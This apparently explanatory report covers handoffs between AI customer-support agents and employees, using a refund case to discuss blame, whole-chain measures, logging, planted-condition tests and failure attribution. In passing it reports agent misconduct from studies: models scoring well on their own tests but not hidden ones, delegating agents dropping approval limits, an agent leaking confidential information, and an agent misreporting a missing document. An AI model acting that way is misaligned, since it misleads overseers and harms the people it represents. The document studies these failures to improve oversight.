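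These are a few famous accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common such blame is. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even though automation had limited their ability to intervene. That research is about vehicles, but support employees are at least as exposed to blame, because theirs is often the only name the customer has. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is also often the easiest person to sue.

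### When it is fair to hold the employee responsible

Suppose Maria's job includes approving refunds, and she approves one for a machine that turns out to work. Whether she should answer for the mistake depends on how much time and information she had, and on her power to change the outcome.

If she has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If checking the photo and the order properly takes two minutes, she can check at most 240, and the manager who set the target should answer for the rest. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* also asks whether a person's role demanded too much or placed conflicting demands on them. Alibaba's workers, for example, supervised the AI agent while handling their own chats.

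Maria may also have had the wrong information, such as a screen that showed another customer's photo. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about soldiers who work with AI, adds that people can be slow to intervene in a system that has rarely needed their attention. An employee who has seen the software get 500 refunds right will probably look less closely at the next one.

Power is the easiest condition to overlook, because anyone with an "approve" button seems to have it. If the shop's procedure requires Maria to approve whatever the software recommends, she has no decision to make. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calculates that an operator who only carries out a system's instructions has no causal responsibility for the result, even though the law may hold them fully responsible. A case owner therefore needs the power to stop a payment, see the full record and get answers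 from the managers of other teams.

*Forget about handoffs* would replace most handoffs with human oversight. The AI agent stays with the customer while an operator watches several conversations, colour-coded by risk, and steps in where needed. The customer would have to repeat less, but the operator could easily become a crumple zone, blamed when a conversation goes wrong even if the software had marked it as safe and given them little reason to look at it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them by habit, so having the operator approve everything wouldn't solve this. Tomašev and colleagues would ask for human attention mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

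These conditions don't let employees excuse every failure. They don't excuse the missed Friday call, because Maria knew about it, had four days to make it and needed only a telephone. When a condition isn't met, responsibility moves to whoever controlled it, such as the manager who set the target or the team that built the screen.

Maria's duties as case owner don't depend on whether she was at fault. If the back-office agent pays the wrong amount, she still has to explain the mistake to the customer and get it corrected. The error belongs in the review of the team that runs the agent, not in hers.

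## Monitoring the whole chain and finding where a failure began

Each team's figures can look good while many customers go without what they need. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop in a month. The AI agent closes 700 of the chats and passes the other 300 to employees, who mark 270 as solved. Together, the two teams' reports suggest that the shop solves 97% of problems. A manager then follows the same customers for longer:

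| | Reported as solved | Still solved after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 700 | 490, because 210 customers came back about the same problem within seven days |
| Employees | 270 | 243, because 27 customers never got what the shop had promised |
| Total out of 1,000 | 970 (97%) | 733 (73.3%) |

Both teams counted correctly. The mistake was treating a closed chat as a solved problem. The AI agent's chats account for 210 of the 237 customers who make up the difference, and its 70% containment rate gave nobody a reason to look at them.

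Even 73.3% is an estimate, because some of the 210 may have come back with only a small follow-up question and some of the 490 may have given up. If one in ten of the 490 gave up, the figure would fall to 68.4%.

Repeat contacts can also inflate the AI agent's figures. A customer who writes three times and then gives up adds three closed chats to the total. The shop should therefore count all of a customer's contacts about one problem as a single case.

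*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. The missed Friday call could be such an accident, since every team can meet its targets without anyone making the call.

### Five measures for the whole chain

The measures below track a case across teams. A team under pressure could improve its results on any of them without helping customers, so each needs a safeguard.

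| Measure | How to count it | How a team could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution without repeat contact | Share of cases that the shop closes and the customer does not raise again within seven days, through any channel | Record the customer's return as a new problem, or make the shop hard to reach | Match contacts by customer and order, and ask a sample of silent customers whether the problem is solved |
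| Promises kept on time | Share of commitments that the shop fulfils by the original deadline | Leave promises out of the record, or set distant deadlines | Search a sample of chats and calls for unrecorded promises |
| Questions answered twice | Number of questions per case that the customer had already answered | Guess instead of asking | Check how often the guesses are wrong |
| Time to reach a person | Time from the customer's first request to a reply from someone who can deal with the problem | Start the clock at the transfer, or leave out customers who gave up | Take the first request from the chat, and report abandoned waits separately |
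| Notes that preserve every condition | Share of notes in which every unmet condition still blocks the action it should block | Leave conditions out of the record, or paste the whole record into the note | Compare the note with the original messages and the shop's rules, and limit its length |

The seven-day period misses some broken promises. If an employee promises a spare part in two weeks, the customer has no reason to complain in the first seven days. In such cases, the shop should start the seven days at the deadline of the last promise.

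The shop should not count necessary identity checks, or the short summary an employee sends to confirm the case, as repeated questions. Otherwise employees could improve their score by skipping them.

The measure for notes should cover whole cases as well as individual handoffs. If each handoff preserves all the conditions 95% of the time, only about 86% of cases will still have them all after three handoffs (0.95³), assuming the losses are independent and nobody restores what is missing.

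Monitoring should track more than the average waiting time, because many short waits can hide a few very long ones. According to Twilio, an ineffective AI agent wastes 81 seconds on failed attempts before escalating. Measuring the wait only from the transfer would leave that time out.

Cole (2026), in *Is Your AI Escalation Strategy Breaking Customer Trust?*, recommends several similar measures, including the share of escalations in which the employee receives the transcript, the customer's intent and the actions already tried. This share is easy to calculate, but it measures only whether the context arrived, not whether the employee took it in. Cole also recommends tracking how often supervisors override the AI agent, since frequent overrides could mean that it is handling cases it should not.

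No single measure is enough. In the Alibaba experiment, ratings fell for chats that the AI agent finished alone, even though repeat contact did not rise. The shop should look at the measures together and hold every team in the chain responsible for the same results, so that no team can improve its figures by passing problems to another.

### What businesses and customers report

Businesses seem to judge their handoffs more favourably than customers do. Twilio's *Navigating the Data Deluge* surveyed 7,652 consumers and 660 business leaders in 18 markets in April and May 2026. Of the businesses, 84% said their AI agents recognise returning customers and use their history effectively. But 74% of consumers said they have to repeat themselves to AI assistants, and 76% said an employee who takes over has little or no context.

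The Japanese part of the survey shows a similar difference. According to TechTargetジャパン's *「また同じ説明か」 消費者の半数が離脱するAIチャットbotの“記憶喪失”* (2026), 83% of business leaders thought their chatbots could recognise returning customers and look up earlier exchanges, while 54% of consumers had to repeat information. Only 34 Japanese leaders took part, so the 83% figure is uncertain.

In an earlier survey by Twilio (2025), 90% of 457 business leaders believed their customers were satisfied with conversational AI, but only 59% of 4,800 consumers were. Just 15% of consumers reported a seamless handoff from AI to a person. Satisfaction was higher among those who had used an AI agent in the past three months (67%) than among those whose last contact was longer ago (45%), so the gap may be narrowing.

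These surveys don't measure how often handoffs fail, since someone who repeats themselves in one chat out of ten could truthfully say that it happens. The consumers were not necessarily customers of the businesses surveyed, and a business can recognise a customer without using what they said earlier. Twilio also sells software for connecting customer data, so it has an interest in the problem. Business leaders also reported problems, with 91% in the 2026 survey saying that mistakes by AI had lowered customer satisfaction.

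The surveys do give the shop reasons to check its own logs. In 2026, 71% of consumers said they were willing to leave a conversation early if an AI agent didn't recognise them, and each such departure could count as containment. Customers may also be wrong about whether a handoff took place. Over 70% of consumers in the 2025 survey said they could identify an AI agent, but 90% failed to identify AI-generated voices correctly. The shop should use its systems to establish when a handoff happened, then ask the customer what it was like, such as whether they had to repeat anything.

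### One identifier for the whole case

To calculate these measures, the shop has to connect chats, phone calls, notes and payments from different systems. It needs a case identifier that stays the same until the case closes, in addition to the identifiers that software already creates:

| Identifier | What it covers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | One request as it moves between systems | The back-office agent's request to pay $400 |
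| Conversation identifier | One chat or call | Monday's chat and Saturday's chat have different ones |
| Case identifier | Everything about one problem | Both chats, the photo check, the payment and the Friday call |

When the customer writes on Saturday, software can look for an open case with the same account and order. If it finds more than one, the chatbot should ask which problem the customer means. An employee who makes or answers a call also has to attach it to the case, or anyone reading the record may think nobody spoke to the customer.

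Standards already exist for connecting records from different systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to an AI model. The spans from one request make up a trace. W3C's *Trace Context* standardises the labels that carry a trace's identifier with each web request.

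OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines shared names for models, agents and related events, and includes a conversation identifier. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows developers to add that identifier to other spans and logs too. A shop could add its case identifier in the same way.

Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development and that every recent release had changed them. PlexusOne's open-source project *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI* lists handoffs among the things the conventions lack and proposes extra fields. Some of that list is out of date, since newer versions cover workflows and tool calls, but Greptime's version history mentions no fields for handoffs. The shop will probably have to define its own handoff fields for now.

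Consistent names matter even when all the information is recorded. After an update in July 2026, the AI components of Drupal, a system for running websites, recorded everything needed to reconstruct a conversation, including calls between agents. But according to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, other software could find this information only by searching for special prefixes in a free-form list of tags. An investigator who didn't know the prefixes could easily conclude that the records were missing.

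### What to log at each handoff

Logs often contain what each agent wrote and leave out what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three AI systems and asked language models which component had caused each failure, and at which step. They then removed parts of the logs:

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
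|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, an investigator can see that the back-office agent paid $370 but cannot tell whether it ignored the fee waiver or never received it. For each handoff, the shop should therefore log:

- the case identifier, the reason for the handoff, and the times when the sender proposed it and the receiver accepted it;
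- who the sender and receiver were, with the version and instructions of any AI agent;
- the exact handoff note, with a link to the record behind it;
- what the receiver's screen or prompt actually contained;
- the open commitments and unmet conditions before and after the handoff;
- the receiver's first actions and the results that the systems returned.

The log should also link each action to whoever authorised it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that worked for different people or organisations. When these agents delegated work, they often changed the limits on it, for example by dropping a price ceiling or an approval requirement, and the final records sometimes could not be traced back to the original instructions.

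### Limits set by privacy and cost

A log of everything an agent read includes a lot of information about the customer. In Twilio's 2025 survey, 66% of consumers felt uneasy about an AI agent having access to their full history with a business, yet 54% thought AI agents rarely or never had context about them. The shop can reduce this conflict by giving each agent only what it needs for the case and restricting the full log to investigators.

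OpenTelemetry's tools should not record a model's input or output text by default. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a course page, recommends storing this text separately, with only a reference to it in the trace. The shop can then restrict access to the text and delete it before the record of times and actions. It should keep the text at least until any promise has come due and the period for repeat contact has ended, because nobody knows before then whether the case has failed.

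The identifier should be a random number, not the customer's email address. Traces can also carry extra data, known as baggage, from one system to the next. Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* warns that personal details in baggage can reach an outside service. If the shop put the customer's name in the baggage, the courier's system might receive it with every request.

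Reviewing cases is likely to cost more than storing them. A person who spends six minutes on each case would need 100 hours to review 1,000. A random sample of 150 takes 15 hours and has about a 95% chance of including at least one case with a fault that affects 2% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). A sample of this size is more likely to miss rarer faults, so the shop should also review every case with a large payment or a missed deadline.

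A language model can read more transcripts, but according to *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), asking a powerful model to apply a complicated policy is expensive, and the model may reach a different verdict when it reads the same case again. Mazza and Levi instead had smaller models answer narrow questions and used ordinary code to combine the answers. Across four tasks, including one about escalation in customer dialogues, this approach had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, and its verdicts were much more consistent than those of reasoning models.

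The shop could adopt the same division of work. A small model could answer questions such as "Does this message contain a request for a person?" and "Does this message contain a promise?" instead of judging whether a handoff went well. Code could then calculate the waiting time and look for a matching entry in the commitment record. People should still check a sample of the model's answers, especially after the shop changes its policy.

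### Test cases with a planted condition and promise

Live cases reveal a failure only after it has affected a customer. To look for failures earlier, the shop can send invented customers through the chain, each with a condition and a promise that the testers already know.

The tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* offer a useful model, but they plant only an unmet condition. For the shop, a tester also needs to plant a promise and follow it until it falls due:

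| Stage | What the note or record should contain | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: AI agent passes the chat to Maria | $400 refund, but only after the photo check | Maria does not tell the customer that the refund is certain |
| Monday: Maria passes the refund to the back-office agent | The photo condition, the fee waiver and the Friday call | The agent asks for the photo check and does not pay |
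| Wednesday: the returns team confirms the fault | The condition as met, with a link to the decision | The agent pays $400 once, without deducting $30 |
| Friday: the call falls due | The call as an open commitment, with the name of whoever must make it | That person calls after 5 p.m. |
| Saturday: the customer writes again | The payment and the result of the call | The chatbot answers without asking about the fault again |

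Testers should score the note separately from the action, because the outcome can be safe even when the note is damaged. They should also run a control in which the back-office agent receives the condition in its original words. If the agent still pays too early, a better note won't fix the problem.

A third thing to score is how the agents behaved while reaching the result. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but one agent scored only four out of ten for conduct because it had revealed confidential information. Similarly, in the shop's test, an agent could pay the correct refund after showing the customer somebody else's order.

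Some tests should also leave out the name of the team the agent needs to contact. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents usually contacted a colleague when the task named that colleague as the holder of a missing document, but often failed to do so otherwise, even though they had a directory. If a note names the returns team as the one to ask, the test can't show whether the back-office agent would have found the right team itself.

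Other tests should contain a false statement. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against the source. A tester could write that the returns team has approved the photo when the returns system shows it hasn't. If the agent tries to pay and the payment system blocks it, the outcome for the customer is correct, but the test has still revealed a weakness in the agent.

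The team that builds an agent shouldn't write all its tests. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build agents for business tasks such as reviewing invoices and answering bank customers. The models also wrote tests for their agents, with a median of 7.5 cases, and 86 of 132 builds reached a nearly perfect score on them. In the builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that left room for improvement, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on these tests but 3.2 points on tests the model had not seen. People can make the same mistake, so someone outside the team should write some of the cases and keep them hidden from the team.

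The shop should also run each case several times, because one success may be luck. A chain that handles a case correctly 90% of the time will do so three times in a row only 73% of the time. AppSci-Bench's main score counts the worst of three builds for each test case. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% in one set-up, while its average was 58.3%.

When tests involve employees, they should know that the shop sometimes sends invented customers, and the tests should run when they won't delay real customers. If managers use the results to rank individuals, employees will try to spot the test customers and treat them better than everyone else.

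### Four questions for locating a loss

Suppose the customer receives $370 because the back-office agent deducted the collection fee. The investigator can ask four questions about the waiver:

| Question | Where to look | What to fix if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sender know it? | The sender's messages and screen | How the sender obtains information |
| Did the sender pass it on? | The exact handoff note | The note or its template |
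| Did the receiver see it? | The receiver's screen or prompt | The connection, the display or the access rights |
| Did the receiver act on it? | The log of actions | The receiver's instructions, tools, authority or workload |

Maria knew about the waiver because she granted it, and she recorded it in the last line of her note. But the connection between the two systems cut off that line. The third answer is therefore no, and the shop has to repair the connection. If the log had contained only Maria's note and the payment, the investigator would probably have blamed the agent.

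In a longer chain, the investigator should start with the agent that made the visible mistake and ask the same questions about each earlier handoff until they find the missing information. An employee doesn't "see" information just because it is somewhere in the system. If Maria had to scroll through 40 messages to find a promise while the customer waited, the shop should first improve the screen.

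AppSci-Bench shows the method at work on a larger scale. In one of its set-ups, a coordinating agent learned what the business wanted and then gave written instructions to a second agent, which wrote the code. The coding agent could not see the first agent's conversation. Srivastava and colleagues examined 292 builds by seven models, checking whether the code used the required name for attached files, "file_data", and whether its replies contained the required fields. They sorted each failure into one of three groups:

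- The coordinating agent never obtained the detail.
- It had the detail but did not pass it on.
- The coding agent received the detail and still made a mistake.

The second group, loss at the handoff, contained 29 builds, or 9.9% of the total. All 29 lost the name for attached files. In one build, the instructions described the document's text only as "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed several names, none of them correct, so the finished system never read the contract it was supposed to review.

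In 19 of the other 25 failures, the coordinating agent had never obtained the required reply fields. In the remaining six, the coding agent had received them and still got them wrong. A better handoff note would not have helped with any of these, so attributing every missing detail to the handoff would have made the audit misleading.

The 9.9% is a minimum for this system, because the audit looked for exact names and could not detect lost background knowledge or customer preferences. It also includes tasks without attachments, and the rate was 23% among the 126 builds that needed to read one. Losses by model ranged from none of 18 builds for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to eight of 18 for GPT-OSS-120B. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both read the attachments when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent could read the requirements and write the code.

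Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in a task about reviewing documents for compliance, which had no separate section describing the required format. Builds that lost the name averaged 0.18 on that task, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models lost the name more often, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, a fixed field that the coordinating agent had to copy word for word would have been an easy precaution.

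### Where a failure begins

The four questions work well for missing information but less well for a false statement, such as a note from Maria that wrongly reports the photo as approved. Suppose the back-office agent accepts the note, and a payment check that should have caught the mistake allows the payment.

Researchers would disagree about where this failure began. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have prevented it, which here is Maria's note. Chen and colleagues would choose the payment check, because the shop could still have recovered until the check failed to do its job. The shop should record both steps, since fixing only one would leave the other fault in place.

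It also helps to classify failures so that the shop can recognise recurring ones. The best-known scheme for groups of AI agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which appeared in 2025. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes it, MAST organises 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure, in three categories:

- System design issues: the back-office agent's instructions might never mention that an employee can waive a fee.
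- Misalignment between agents: Maria assumes that the agent will check the photo, while the agent assumes that she has done so.
- Task verification: the helpdesk might let someone close the case without checking that the customer has had the call.

The examples are from the refund case and call for different repairs: clearer roles, a better handoff or a stricter condition for closing the case. A language model categorized the 1,642 records, so some labels may be wrong.

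MAST mostly concerns agents that work together under one system. Shekkizhar and colleagues' scheme is more useful when the shop's agent deals with a courier's or supplier's agent. Its 20 types of failure cover how agents find and delegate to one another, keep their records consistent, check claims, and behave towards the people they represent. One agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that held the document. Another noticed that a merchant's claim about a delay contradicted the warehouse records, then abandoned the purchase anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues can't say how common each type would be in ordinary use, because they designed the scenarios to expose failures and relied partly on automatic labelling.

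### How well AI models find the responsible step

Language models find the agent responsible for a failure more often than the exact step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), using Who&When, a collection of failed runs by AI agents. Its short transcripts averaged nine steps and its long ones 29.

| Model | Short: right agent | Short: right step | Long: right agent | Long: right step |
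|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step in long transcripts is a single transcript. Newer models may do better.

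Some of the errors probably come from incomplete logs rather than the models. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not what they read, and Chen and colleagues found that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases. But even with full logs and the correct answer to the task, the models in Chen and colleagues' own tests found the right step only 30% of the time. Without the correct answer, the figure fell to 26%. That condition may be closer to a support case where nobody has yet established what the customer should have received.

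Trying out a correction helps a little. When Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step in 33% of cases. The shop could do the same in a test copy of its payment system by giving the back-office agent a corrected note and seeing whether it pays $400, but the shop can't rerun Maria's conversation with the customer this way.

Human experts don't always agree on where a failure began either. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. A model's answer may sometimes be reasonable even if it differs from the final label.

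Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain information about failures that doesn't appear in their answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's internal activity. For a Qwen model on short transcripts, the classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with at most 14% when they asked the model directly. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled failures. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model through a supplier's service usually doesn't have.

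For now, the shop should use a model's answer to decide where to look first, and have a person check that answer before anyone changes a procedure or criticises an employee. Many cases won't need the model's judgement. If conditions and promises have their own fields, ordinary software can compare them before and after each handoff and identify the note that first omitted the Friday call.
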